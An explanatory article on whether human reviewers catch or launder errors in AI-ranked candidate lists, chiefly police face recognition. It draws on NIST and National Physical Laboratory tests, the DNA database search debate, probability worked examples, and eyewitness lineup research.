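# Human review of AI-ranked shortlists: does it catch errors or lend them authority?

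## What an AI-ranked shortlist is and what the reviewer is meant to add

An AI-ranked shortlist is a set of candidates that a computer system selects from a much larger pool, ranks by score and gives to a person, who makes the choice. Police forces use such lists to identify faces from surveillance cameras. Fingerprint bureaus search crime-scene prints against those on file in much the same way. *IARPA N2N (Sequestered)*, a fingerprint test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports the software's miss rate at successive depths of the list. Some diagnostic software gives doctors a ranked list of diseases that would fit a patient's symptoms. Hiring software ranks applicants for recruiters, and people who rate the outputs of AI models may see several answers already ranked by another program.

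In each case the organisation can say that a human made the decision, but the review may not have improved it. The reviewer may notice that the top-ranked option is wrong, or may agree with it, in which case the wrong option goes forward with apparent support from both the AI and the reviewer.

### One face search, from photograph to lead

*Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the steps of a police face search from the court file of the Detroit theft case that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams. The search began with three stills from a surveillance video. A picture of the person police want to identify is called the probe. Under guidelines from the Major Cities Chiefs Association, a body of American police chiefs, a trained person should first judge whether the probe is good enough to search.

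The software then converts the face in the probe into a string of numbers and compares it with the strings for all the faces in a database, called the gallery. Detroit's gallery held about 49 million images: current and expired Michigan driving licences, state identity cards and arrest photographs. Each comparison yields a similarity score, and the highest-scoring images become the candidate list. Detroit's system ran two recognition programs side by side, and each returned 243 candidates.

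A similarity score is a number on the vendor's own scale, but it is easy to misread as a measure of certainty. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk on NIST's tests, gives the scores that two recent algorithms produced for pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One returned 6,803.72 and the other 0.4118. Both scores counted as strong matches, but neither is the probability that the pictures show the same man.

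An image analyst then compares the features of each face on the list with the probe and either picks a candidate or reports that none fits. The pick becomes an investigative lead. In principle, a lead proves nothing by itself and only gives detectives a name to look into by checking alibis and collecting other evidence. The police chiefs' guidelines describe the analyst's review as "arguably the most important" step. In Britain, more than one officer typically looks at the candidates, for instance the officer who ran the search and the one investigating the crime, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software behind the UK's Police National Database.

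### Why somebody always comes first

Any set of scores has a highest one, so someone ranks first even when the person sought is not in the database. If the thief in Detroit had never held a Michigan licence and never been arrested there, the software would still have returned 243 faces. They would have belonged to the innocent people, out of 49 million images, whom the software rated most like the thief.

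A system can avoid this by applying a threshold, a minimum score below which it returns nobody. Grother distinguishes "investigation" searches, which have no threshold and give the reviewer, say, the best eight candidates however weak their scores, from "identification" searches, which return only candidates above the threshold and can return none. Police searches for leads usually resemble investigation searches, because a threshold strict enough to keep out lookalikes also rejects true matches from bad photographs. The reviewer then has to recognize when none of the candidates is a match.

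A target-present list contains the true match and a target-absent list does not, and the reviewer does not know which kind is on the screen. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) classifies the reviewer's possible answers by the kind of list. On a target-present list, picking the true match is a hit, picking somebody else is a misidentification, and saying "none" is a miss. On a target-absent list, picking anybody is a false alarm and saying "none" is a correct rejection. A misidentification and a false alarm have the same effect on an innocent person whose name goes to the detectives, but a study needs to count them separately, because a reviewer who is good at finding a face that is there may be poor at recognising that it is not. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, an account of NIST's test design by the vendor Neurotechnology, gives the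 reviewer the duties of finding the right person if present and rejecting every candidate if not. How often each kind of list turns up depends on the use. A passport office looking for people who apply under a second name will see mostly target-absent lists, since most applicants are honest.

Choosing from a list also differs from verifying a single pair. In verification, the reviewer decides whether two photographs show the same person, and can err only by matching photographs of different people or by failing to match photographs of the same person. With a list, the reviewer may also be tempted to pick the closest face even when none is a good match. Sometimes a second examiner receives only the probe and the face that the first reviewer chose. This is verification, but the pair is unusual because both the software and the first reviewer have already selected the face for its likeness to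 the probe. An examiner's accuracy on ordinary pairs may therefore be a poor predictor of their accuracy on such a pair.

### How often today's systems rank the true match first

When the photographs are good, facial recognition software almost always ranks the true match first. The National Physical Laboratory ran 3,513 searches with pictures of 401 volunteers, all of whom had a reference photograph in a gallery of about 180,000 images. The true match came first in 3,510 searches and second in two. In the remaining search, the software could not extract a usable face from the picture.

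NIST searches larger galleries. In its August 2025 round, the American company ROC had a rank-1 miss rate (the share of searches in which the true match was not in first place) of just under "0.001 percent", according to Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm’s consistent performance in NIST tests*. The photographs came from immigration lanes and traveller kiosks, and the gallery held 1.6 million faces. NIST normally gives miss rates as proportions, so the true figure is probably 0.001, or about one search in a thousand. Biometric Update's *STCon edges in among established facial recognition accuracy leaders in NIST 1:N* reported that the leading algorithms were mostly the same in February 2026. In August 2026 the French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its errors in the test of visa photographs against border photographs had fallen by more than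 40% since its 2025 entry. White and colleagues (2015) cited an earlier NIST test on police mugshots, in which the leading algorithms put the right person in the top ten in between 80% and 97% of searches.

Poor images are harder to summarise, because NIST's recent test on video counts errors in another way. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, compared the best algorithm of 2015 with the best of 2024 on the same footage:

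| Footage | Gallery size | Miss rate, best of 2015 | Miss rate, best of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| Airport concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Television journalism | 935 | 62% | 20% |

A miss here means that the true match did not score above a threshold. Some of those people will have come first on the list with a weak score, so the share ranked first must be at least as high as the table suggests, and perhaps a good deal higher. But the galleries are tiny compared with Michigan's 49 million images, and a larger gallery holds more lookalikes, which would lower that share. The table therefore can't be used to determine how often a current system would rank the right person first for a blurred still from a shop camera. It does show that the systems have improved quickly and that their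 accuracy still depends heavily on the kind of footage.

Grother says face search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the photograph there is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited. The talk includes a trial in which Grother's own 2004 portrait was placed in a gallery with 12 million other people. Recent algorithms found it from pictures in shadow and even from one with the face turned 90 degrees away. Other pictures still gave trouble. The portrait ranked outside the top 50 for one, 15th with a single algorithm for another, and first but with a weak score for a third.

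Low resolution can hide the true match and, worse, put a wrong candidate at the top of the list. When an image shrinks to something like 32 by 24 pixels, the software can give high scores to pairs of different people, so the wrong candidate may look like a strong match. A reviewer is not much help with such images. Merino and colleagues found that people judging pairs in which one face had only ten pixels between the pupils were right 50.7% of the time, which is about chance.

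### Catching an error and laundering it

The reviewer is there to catch the software's errors, meaning searches in which the top candidate is the wrong person. A study can measure this with the catch rate, which is the share of those searches in which the reviewer either answers "none" or picks the true match from further down the list. Rejecting the first face and then picking another wrong one doesn't count as a catch, because the machine suggested that candidate too. Answering "none" on a target-present list is only a partial success, because it spares an innocent person but misses the guilty one. A study should report these cases separately from corrections.

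Laundering an error takes two steps. First, the reviewer accepts a wrong candidate. Then someone else, such as a detective or a judge, treats that acceptance as independent confirmation of what the software found. Researchers can measure the first step by counting misidentifications and false alarms. To measure the second, an experimenter could give two groups of detectives the same case file, telling both that the software ranked the suspect first but telling only one that a trained examiner confirmed the match. The difference in the groups' confidence would show how much the examiner's confirmation added.

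The likelihood ratio measures how much weight an examiner's acceptance deserves. Suppose, to take invented figures, that examiners accept 90 out of 100 top-ranked candidates who are true matches, and 45 out of 100 who are lookalikes. An acceptance is then twice as probable for a true match as for a lookalike, so the likelihood ratio is 2, and an acceptance should double the odds that the police have the right person. Detectives who go from doubtful to nearly certain because of an acceptance are giving it far too much weight.

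A reviewer can lend authority to the software's mistake without being lazy or overawed by the computer. Automation bias, the habit of giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants, is one cause. But a careful reviewer who never sees a score can make the same mistake as the software because the two faces really do look alike. The reviewer's honest agreement then adds little, because the software chose the candidate for the same resemblance the reviewer noticed. Hiding ranks and scores would address automation bias but not this second cause.

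In their 2021 evidence to the UK Parliament, *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*, White, Towler and colleagues argued against relying on detectives to catch a wrong lead when they test it. An error at one stage of an investigation affects how people interpret later information, so the evidence that ought to expose a bad lead can seem to support it.

### Three baselines

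To tell whether the reviewer improves the final answer, a test has to compare the machine alone, the human alone, and both together on the same searches. A high catch rate by itself does not show that review helps, because reviewers who answered "none" to every search would catch every error but also lose every true match.

The machine alone sounds simple, but the result depends heavily on the rule for turning a list into an answer. The National Physical Laboratory's figures show by how much. Besides its 3,513 target-present searches it ran 3,914 in which the person was not in the gallery. A machine that always names the top candidate gets 3,510 of the 7,427 right, or 47%, since it is wrong on every target-absent search. With a threshold of 0.9 the same software named nobody wrongly on the target-absent searches and still put forward the true match in 91.9% of the others, which makes about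 96% right overall. A reviewer who got 80% of these searches right would look like a great improvement on the first machine and a serious step down from the second. (The nearly even mix of the two kinds of search was the laboratory's choice, and another mix would move both figures.)

A reviewer might add something when the true match ranks first but scores below the threshold. In the same data, this happened in about 280 searches, and the 0.9 threshold discarded the match. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 lets in false positives at very uneven rates. At that setting, 9.9% of target-absent searches for Black women produced one, compared with 0.04% of those for White people. Some years earlier, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) had described the same problem. For at least 5% of images, the search often succeeded but the score was too low to distinguish the match from a false one, so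 a person had to decide.

Human-alone performance is hard to define because nobody can look through 49 million photographs. A workable version gives reviewers the same faces in shuffled order, without scores. White and colleagues shuffled the faces this way in their passport experiment, where untrained people got more than half of the lists wrong. Comparing reviewers who see the shuffled list with reviewers who see the ranked one isolates the effect of showing rank and score. It doesn't measure the effect of the software filling the list with lookalikes, which requires another set of faces that no algorithm has picked.

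To test the software and reviewers together, the experimenter gives reviewers the lists, ranks and scores they would see on the job and marks their final answers. This is the result that matters to anyone whose photograph is in the gallery, but standard benchmarks measure only the machine's list. White and colleagues told Parliament in 2021 that tests of the whole system were rare, and that the operational trials of live face recognition had not reported how accurate the human operators were.

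## The probability of a right pick from a ranked list

How far to trust a reviewer's pick depends on the reviewer's skill, how often the true match is on the list, how many candidates the list holds, and whether the reviewer is reacting to the same resemblance that put those candidates on the list. Elementary probability is enough to work out each effect. The rates in the examples are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, except where they come from a named study or test.

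### How often the true match is on the list

Suppose that when a list contains the true match, a reviewer picks it 60% of the time, picks someone else 20% of the time and answers "none" the other 20%. When the true match is missing, the reviewer still picks someone 40% of the time. Suppose also that this reviewer works in three offices and reviews 1,000 lists in each.

| Lists containing the true match | Hits | Misidentifications | False alarms | Share of picks that are right |
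|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 540 | 180 | 40 | 71% |
| 500 | 300 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 50 | 30 | 10 | 380 | 7% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three offices, but a pick is probably right in the first and wrong about 13 times out of 14 in the third. If a share *p* of the lists contains the true match, the probability that a pick is right is 0.6*p* / (0.6*p* + 0.2*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*)). Misidentifications keep this probability from exceeding 75%, and it falls towards zero as true matches become rare. For half the picks in the third office to be right, the reviewer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 40% to about 2%.

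The value of *p* depends on whether the person is in the gallery and, if so, whether the software lists them. If half the people sought are in the gallery and the software lists 90% of those, *p* is 45%. The share of people sought who are in the gallery is usually the harder number to find. Detectives looking at a list can't tell whether the thief ever held a driving licence, though a police force could roughly estimate the share from cases it later solved by other means.

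White and colleagues put the true match on half of their test lists, but they cited an estimate that only 1 in 400 real passport applications was fraudulent. Even if every fraudster had an earlier passport in the gallery and the software always found it, only about 1 in 270 of this reviewer's picks would be right.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer's rates stay the same whatever the mix of lists, which is doubtful. White and colleagues expected real performance to be worse than in their test, because people in laboratory studies of photo-ID checks were poorer at detecting mismatches when only 10% of the cards were mismatched. A reviewer who rarely sees a true match may also get into the habit of answering "none", which would reduce hits but also false alarms against innocent people. So a test with an even mix of lists can measure hits and false alarms under its own conditions, but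 its share of right picks does not apply to an office with a different mix.

### What a longer list adds

If a list lacks the true match and the reviewer accepts each candidate independently with probability *f*, the chance of rejecting all *k* candidates is (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of at least one false acceptance is then 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. If *f* is 2%, this is 15% for a list of eight and 87% for a list of 100. For 243 candidates, the number that each of Detroit's two programs returned, it is over 99%.

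Those last figures are too pessimistic, because the formula assumes that the reviewer is as likely to wrongly accept the hundredth candidate as the first. On a ranked list, similarity falls with each position. Suppose the reviewer has a 2% chance of wrongly accepting the first candidate, and the chance for each later candidate is a tenth lower than for the one above. The chance of a false acceptance is then 11% for eight candidates and only 18% for 100, since most of the risk comes from candidates near the top.

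The formula also assumes that the judgments are independent. A reviewer who is tired or eager for a result may accept too readily all the way down a list, which concentrates false acceptances in a few lists. For the same average *f*, this too lowers the share of lists with at least one false acceptance.

A larger gallery has the opposite effect. With millions of faces to choose from, the software can fill every place on the list with a better lookalike, so *f* rises at every rank. In White and colleagues' passport experiment, people did badly even on lists without the true match. The years between photographs could not explain this, because ageing had made a difference only when the true match was on the list. The researchers suspected that the task was hard because the software could find confusable faces among more than a million passports.

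The same problem arises in other kinds of forensic work. In *Hidden Multiple Comparisons Increase Forensic Error Rates*, VanderPlas, Carriquiry and Hofmann (2024) argue that a single forensic conclusion often rests on many comparisons, some implicit, and that large databases and fast algorithms have made close non-matches a critical problem. The study dealt with cut wires, and the University of Nebraska-Lincoln (2024) reported in its announcement that mistaken identifications could reach one in ten or more. VanderPlas explained there that extra comparisons make an examiner more likely to find the right match, but also more likely to find a wrong one.

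A longer list is more likely to include the true match. One algorithm in Grother's demonstration ranked the right portrait 15th, so a list of eight would have left it out. Whether the extra places are worth having depends on how many true matches they add. Suppose 1,000 searches are run, half of them for people in the gallery, and going from eight candidates to 100 raises the number of lists with the true match from 400 to 450. A reviewer with a 60% hit rate gains 30 hits. In the 500 searches for people who are not in the gallery, false acceptances rise from 54 to 91, even on the milder assumption that each candidate is less tempting than the one above. The longer list therefore adds 37 wrong picks in those searches, compared with 30 right picks in the others. The trade-off is even worse with photographs as good as the National Physical Laboratory's, because the true match is almost always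 near the top, so the lower places add few right picks but still give the reviewer more chances to pick the wrong person.

### The dispute over DNA database searches

If a bigger search is more likely to turn up somebody by chance, the evidence against that person seems weaker. Statisticians have argued about this in DNA cases since the 1990s. Kaye (2025), in *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence*, distinguishes "confirmation cases", in which police test the DNA of someone they already suspect, from "trawl" cases, in which they find the suspect by running a crime-scene profile through a database.

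*A Bayesian network approach to the database search problem in criminal proceedings* (Biedermann, Vuille and Taroni, 2012) starts with an island where every inhabitant is equally likely to have left a bloodstain and 1% of people share its DNA profile. Suppose 101 people live there, and police test one suspect, who matches. On average, one of the other 100 islanders would also match, so the odds that the suspect left the stain are even.

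Now suppose that the police had no suspect and searched a database of 51 islanders, in which exactly one person matched. The search clears the other 50 and leaves 50 islanders untested, among whom the expected number of matches is 0.5. The odds are then 2 to 1 that the suspect is guilty. The search slightly strengthens the case because it rules people out.

The opposing sides reached different conclusions because they asked different questions. In *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search* (1996), Balding and Donnelly asked whether the suspect was the source. Before the search, the odds of that were 1 to 100. The evidence has a likelihood ratio of 200, which raises the odds to 2 to 1. In 1999, Anders Stockmarr asked whether the source was anywhere in the database. The odds of that were already 51 to 50, and the likelihood ratio is only 1.96,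 but the resulting odds are again 2 to 1. The results must agree because, once everyone else in the database is ruled out, "the source is in the database" and "the suspect is the source" are equivalent.

Suppose the island has *M* people, the database contains *N* of them, and an innocent person matches with probability *p*. For the suspect, the prior odds are 1/(*M* − 1) and the likelihood ratio is (*M* − 1)/(*p*(*M* − *N*)), which Slooten and Meester derived in *Forensic Identification* (2012). For the database as a whole, the prior odds are *N*/(*M* − *N*) and the likelihood ratio is 1/(*Np*). Either way, the posterior odds are 1/(*p*(*M* − *N*)).

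The advice to courts depended on which ratio was considered. In 1996, a committee of the US National Research Council recommended that experts multiply the match probability by the size of the database, which on the island would turn 1% into 51%. Its predecessor in 1992 had wanted the trial to exclude the DNA markers used in the search and present only additional ones. Kaye explains the reasoning by comparing it to a lottery. One ticket has a negligible chance of winning, but *N* tickets have *N* times that chance. Similarly, a database containing only innocent people will produce a match with a probability of up to *Np*.

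Balding and Donnelly accepted the arithmetic but argued that it was irrelevant to the case, because a court tries one person, not everyone in the database. They imagined a database of everyone on earth in which exactly one profile matches. If the laboratory made no mistake, that person must be the source. Yet a match in such a database was certain, so an argument that discounts matches from large databases would treat this one as worthless. They also pointed out that a defence lawyer could ask for a database search after the suspect had matched, and then claim that finding nobody else had weakened the prosecution's case.

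They conceded that the overall case may be much weaker when police find someone through a search. A suspect in a confirmation case usually came to attention for some other reason, such as a witness or a motive, while a person found through a search may have nothing else against them. In the island example, the prior odds for the person found through a search are 1 to 100, and it would be a bad mistake to combine the likelihood ratio of 200 with the prior odds for someone detectives already had grounds to suspect.

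The mathematical part of the dispute is now settled. In *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy*, Meester and Sjerps noted that both camps used likelihood ratios yet reached opposite conclusions. In *DNA database matches*, Meester and Slooten (2020) later showed that the two approaches are equivalent, and that the choice of which ratio to report depends on the question and the other information in the case. According to Kaye, most journal articles now hold that the match probability does not need to be multiplied, and the leading American rulings allow prosecutors to present it unadjusted. Some still disagree with both camps. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) maintains that neither side is completely right.

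Biedermann and colleagues observe that the problem can arise with any searchable evidence, not just DNA. The low starting odds carry over to faces, since someone the police know about only from a face search begins as one person among millions. The benefit of ruling others out carries over poorly, because face software gives everybody a score and rules nobody out. Balding and Donnelly assumed that exactly one person matched, and their simplest formula assumed that the true source was certain to match, but with a poor photograph the right person may be well down the ranking.

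Another difference is that face search software is designed to pick out people who resemble the probe, so an error rate from random pairs is of little use. A check on DNA statistics, described by Kaye, illustrates the problem. Researchers in New Zealand compared all 10,907 profiles in the national database with one another. With about 59 million pairs and a theoretical match probability of around 1 in 50 million, they expected roughly one match but found ten. One came from a man who had given a sample twice under different names, eight were pairs of twins or brothers, and the last was apparently a coincidence. The theory had been right about unrelated people, but people who resemble each other for a reason matched much more often.

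### When reviewer and software see the same resemblance

Suppose an examiner comparing random pairs of photographs says "match" for 80% of the true matches and 2% of the wrong pairs. The examiner's "match" then has a likelihood ratio of 80/2, or 40, which is respectable evidence. Now suppose the candidates come from a face search, so the wrong ones are all lookalikes. The examiner still accepts 80% of the true matches but also accepts 40% of the wrong candidates. The likelihood ratio drops to 80/40, or 2, even though the examiner is as careful and skilled as before.

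An investigator who treats the examiner's opinion as independent of the software's score will greatly overrate it. Suppose the odds that a certain man is the person in the probe image are 1 to 4,000 before anyone looks at his face. The software gives him a score that is 1,000 times more probable for a true match than for a wrong one, which brings the odds to 1 to 4. Then the examiner agrees that it's him. If the investigator counts this as independent evidence worth a factor of 40, the odds become 10 to 1, or a 91% probability of a true match. The right factor is 2, which gives odds of 1 to 2, or 33%, so he is probably the wrong man.

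The investigator mistakenly counts one resemblance twice, because the software's score already reflects most of what the examiner noticed. The probability of getting both the score and the examiner's agreement is the probability of the score times the probability of agreement *given that score*. So the examiner's error rate has to come from candidates with similarly high scores. The 2% came from random pairs, most of which would have scored very low.

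The more the reviewer and the software make the same errors, the less evidence the reviewer's acceptance provides. A reviewer who accepts whoever the software ranks first adds nothing, because they are as likely to accept a wrong candidate as a true match, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. A reviewer who notices something the software did not use, such as a scar or a tattoo on the neck, may reject nearly all the lookalikes, and the ratio could stay near 40. If the reviewer accepts 10% of the lookalikes, the ratio is 8.

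A second examiner helps less when both examiners tend to make the same mistakes. If two examiners each accept 80% of true matches and 40% of lookalikes, the ratio for each is 2. If their errors are independent, they will both accept 64% of true matches and 16% of lookalikes, which raises the ratio to 4. But if they accept exactly the same true matches and lookalikes, the second opinion adds nothing and the ratio remains 2. Hiding the first examiner's conclusion from the second prevents one from influencing the other, but both can still be fooled by the same resemblance.

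### When overruling the machine raises accuracy

Even a reviewer who brings new information can lower accuracy, because anyone who can reject the software's wrong answers can also reject its right ones. Let *a* be the share of cases the software gets right, *c* the share of its errors the reviewer corrects, and *o* the share of its right answers the reviewer overturns. Review changes accuracy by *c*(1 − *a*) − *oa*.

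If a machine is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who corrects 40% of its errors and overturns only 5% of its right answers will lower its accuracy. In 2,000 cases, the machine gives 1,900 right answers and makes 100 errors. The reviewer fixes 40 of the errors but overturns 95 of the right answers, a net loss of 55 right answers, so accuracy falls by 2.75 percentage points to 92.25%.

A reviewer improves accuracy only if the share of errors they correct is more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times the share of right answers they overturn, where *a* is the machine's accuracy. For this machine, which is right 95% of the time, the factor is 19, so a reviewer who overturns 5% of its right answers must correct more than 95% of its errors. For a machine that is right 99% of the time, the factor is 99, and a reviewer who overturns slightly more than 1% of its right answers will lower accuracy even if they correct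 every error.

Whether a reviewer helps therefore depends on how often the AI is right. The reviewer above corrects errors at eight times the rate at which they spoil right answers. The software in the National Physical Laboratory's test was about 96% right with a threshold of 0.9, so that ratio would have to exceed about 25 for review to help, and this reviewer would do harm. Without a threshold, the software was only 47% right, so the required ratio drops to 0.9 and the same reviewer would help a great deal. Across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a comparison of ways to combine human and AI judgments, the AI was right 77% of the time, so the required ratio is a little over 3.

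In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) apply the same accounting to language models. They took three models' answers to 150 competition-mathematics questions, with 16 attempts at each question, made the most frequent answer the default, and let other methods override it. They call a change from wrong to right a "rescue" and a change from right to wrong a "regression". The gain in accuracy is the number of rescues minus the number of regressions, divided by the number of cases, so replacing one wrong answer with another has no effect.

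They found that when the default answer was wrong, the right one appeared among the 16 attempts only 43% of the time. A method that could only choose from those attempts could therefore have corrected at most 43% of the errors, however well it chose. Any shortlist has this kind of limit. A face reviewer can't pick the true match if it isn't on the list, but can at least answer "none".

Ma and Zhang also varied how much agreement a method needed before it could override the default. When the models solved problems by writing and running programs, requiring the same answer from at least five of eight programs produced 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases. Raising the requirement to six eliminated the regressions and reduced rescues by only 0.22 per 100. But when a more accurate model overrode a less accurate one, requiring all eight of its answers to agree cut rescues from 9.04 per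 100 to 0.52. Using the more accurate model alone generally did at least as well as letting it correct the weaker one. These results don't measure human reviewers, who may make quite different mistakes, but reviewers should also be compared with the best single judge available, not only with the machine they are correcting.

Sending people only the cases in which the AI is unsure makes the reviewer's task much easier. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI had low confidence about 122 items and was right on 46 and wrong on 76, so the required factor was only 0.6. A reviewer could overturn half of the right answers and still raise accuracy by correcting a third of the wrong ones, though people may not manage even that after seeing the AI's answer. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) proposes a way to choose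 which cases to send, but for simplicity it assumes that reviewers never err, which means that more review can never lower accuracy. If reviewers do err, extending review to the cases in which the AI is most reliable can undo the gains from the doubtful ones.

All these calculations treat every error as equally bad, which is hardly right for police work. When the software names an innocent person, a correction may spare them an arrest, while a reviewer who wrongly answers "none" loses a lead. If the first error is ten times as bad as the second, the required factor for the 95% machine falls from 19 to 1.9, and the reviewer who lowered its accuracy by 2.75 points is well worth having. This holds only if the reviewer's mistakes are all wrong answers of "none". A reviewer who rejects the right candidate and picks another face from the list loses the culprit and also puts an innocent person under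 suspicion.

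## What police lineup research says about choosing from a set of faces

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people choose from sets of faces, mainly because eyewitnesses sometimes identify the wrong person. A witness at a police lineup either picks a face or says that the culprit isn't there, and a reviewer with a candidate list has the same options. But the police design a lineup so that they can recognise many wrong picks, a safeguard that a candidate list lacks.

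### How a lineup turns a choice into evidence

A standard American lineup consists of six photographs, one of the suspect and five of fillers, people the police know to be innocent. Wixted and Wells (2017) point out that a witness who guesses at random is far more likely to pick a filler than the suspect. When a witness picks a filler, the police know the answer is wrong and can disregard it. Fitzgerald (2026), in *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, cites field studies with a combined sample of 6,734, in which witnesses picked a filler 24% of the time.

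Wells, Small and colleagues (1998), in *Recommendations for Lineups and Photospreads*, compared a lineup to an experiment. The police hypothesize that the suspect is the culprit, and the witness's answer should be able to contradict that hypothesis. The paper therefore recommended suitable fillers, a warning that the culprit may be absent, an administrator who does not know which person is the suspect, and a record of the witness's confidence at the time. The American Psychology-Law Society kept all four recommendations when it updated its advice in 2020.

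The wrongful conviction of Uriah Courtney, described in the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025), shows why the fillers matter. A sexual assault victim and a passing driver described the attacker as white, about 25 and brown-haired, with a goatee. Three of the five fillers in Courtney's lineup were clean-shaven, and Courtney had the most noticeable goatee. Both witnesses picked him. He served eight years before DNA evidence cleared him and pointed to a man who lived near the crime scene.

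In a fair lineup, the fillers fit the witness's description as well as the suspect does. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis of laboratory studies in which less similar fillers led witnesses to pick the suspect more often, whether the suspect was guilty or innocent.

The warning is meant to counter the witness's expectations. For example, an officer might tell a carjacking victim, before showing a lineup, that the police caught someone in the stolen car. According to the National Academies, the victim may then accept a weaker resemblance, or even seem to recognise the culprit in a lineup that does not include him.

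A lineup administrator who knows which person is the suspect can reveal it with a glance or a change of posture. Such cues lead to more misidentifications and make witnesses more confident in their mistaken choices. The officer who ran Courtney's lineups knew which photograph was Courtney's.

Confidence also tends to grow after the lineup. The victim in Courtney's case first called his photograph the "most similar" and put her confidence at 60%. At the trial, she said she would never forget what he looked like. Experiments have found that even a remark such as "Nice work!" can change a witness's confidence without making the earlier choice any more accurate.

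Researchers still disagree about how far to trust a witness's first statement of confidence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of their review, *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, Wixted and Wells think confidence can be a very good guide to accuracy if the police follow proper procedures. But *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, a study of children and adults, found that high confidence did not predict accuracy. Lindsay, Wixted and colleagues (2025) agree in *Eyewitness suspect identification* that the relationship depends partly on how the police selected the suspect. This matters for face searches because they select people by their appearance.

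### Two theories of how witnesses choose

In 1985, the psychologists Rod Lindsay and Gary Wells proposed that witnesses often make relative judgments, comparing the faces with one another and choosing whoever looks most like the culprit, when they should compare each face with their memory. If the culprit is absent, someone else in the lineup will still look the most like him. Lindsay and Wells suggested a sequential lineup, which shows the faces one at a time so that the witness has to decide about each face before seeing the next.

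Early experiments seemed to support sequential lineups, which produced a higher ratio of correct to incorrect identifications than simultaneous ones. Many American police forces switched to them. Among agencies that answered a 2020 survey by the National Policing Institute, 61% showed photographs sequentially, 24% showed them simultaneously and 13% allowed either method.

Critics objected that the ratio also rises when witnesses become more cautious. Suppose witnesses at a simultaneous lineup pick 60% of guilty suspects and 20% of innocent ones, a ratio of 3. At a sequential lineup they pick 40% and 9%, a ratio of about 4.4. Under the standard statistical model, the witnesses are equally able to tell guilty from innocent suspects in both lineups. To separate ability from caution, researchers plot correct against false identifications at each level of confidence, which is known as receiver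 operating characteristic (ROC) analysis. The National Academies conclude from more than 20 years of such studies that simultaneous lineups have a small but consistent advantage.

Police could make a simultaneous lineup as cautious as a sequential one by acting only on confident identifications, and they would miss fewer guilty suspects. This weakens a possible defense of sequential lineups, that caution is worth having when a mistake may send an innocent person to prison. The International Association of Chiefs of Police accepts both methods.

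Diagnostic feature detection theory, which John Wixted and Laura Mickes proposed in 2014, explains why seeing lineup faces together might help witnesses tell guilty from innocent suspects. If every face has a goatee, the witness can see that the goatee doesn't help to tell them apart and will concentrate on features that differ. A witness who sees only one face may give the goatee too much weight. If relative judgment were the main problem, seeing the faces together should instead make witnesses worse at telling guilty from innocent suspects.

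The theory fits the results of *Unfair Lineups Make Witnesses More Likely to Confuse Innocent and Guilty Suspects* (Colloff, Wade and Strange, 2016). The researchers showed 8,925 participants lineups in which the suspect had a distinctive feature. In the fair lineups, they used one of three police techniques to keep the suspect from standing out, and in the unfair lineups they used none. Participants who saw the unfair lineups were more willing to pick the suspect, but much worse at distinguishing guilty suspects from innocent ones. They were also less accurate at every level of confidence, so relying only on confident witnesses can't correct for an unfair lineup.

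Meyer, Colloff and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling witnesses to actively explore faces and reinstate study-test pose*, found that witnesses did better when they could actively explore the faces in a simultaneous lineup. This is weaker support for the theory, because witnesses could also turn the faces to the angle at which they first saw the culprit, which may have helped their memory.

Both theories could apply to a candidate list. A reviewer might make a relative judgment by settling for the closest of eight faces, or might notice that all eight have the same heavy brow and look at the ears instead.

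### How many suspects are innocent

Fillers are most useful when many of the suspects are innocent. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) revisits a 2016 study with the Houston police. That study estimated that 65% of lineups contained an innocent suspect and found that simultaneous lineups worked better than sequential ones.

Nobody knew for certain which of the Houston suspects were guilty, so the researchers estimated the proportion who were innocent by fitting a statistical model to the witnesses' choices. If every suspect were innocent and every lineup fair, suspects would receive about a sixth of the picks in six-person lineups. A larger share suggests that some of them are guilty. Unfair lineups could distort the estimate, since an innocent suspect who stands out also gets extra picks. Wixted and Mickes report new analyses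 that weigh against this concern, and a laboratory study with a similar design reached similar conclusions about accuracy. The 65% is an estimate for one city, and the proportion elsewhere may be quite different.

### When every face belongs to a possible suspect

A candidate list from a face search has no fillers, the people in a police lineup who are known to be innocent. As far as the reviewer knows, anyone on the list might be the culprit, so nobody can tell at the time that a choice is wrong. Under Association for Psychological Science guidance drawn from Wixted and Wells, a lineup should contain only one suspect.

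Suppose that people pick the culprit from 60% of the sets of six faces that include him and pick somebody else from another 20%. When the culprit is absent, they pick someone from 40% of the sets. If 35% of the sets include the culprit, as the Houston estimate implies, 1,000 sets would give these results:

| Result | One suspect and five fillers | Six possible suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit picked | 210 | 210 |
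| Innocent suspect picked | 43 | 330 |
| Filler picked | 287 | 0 |
| Share of suspect picks that are right | 83% | 39% |

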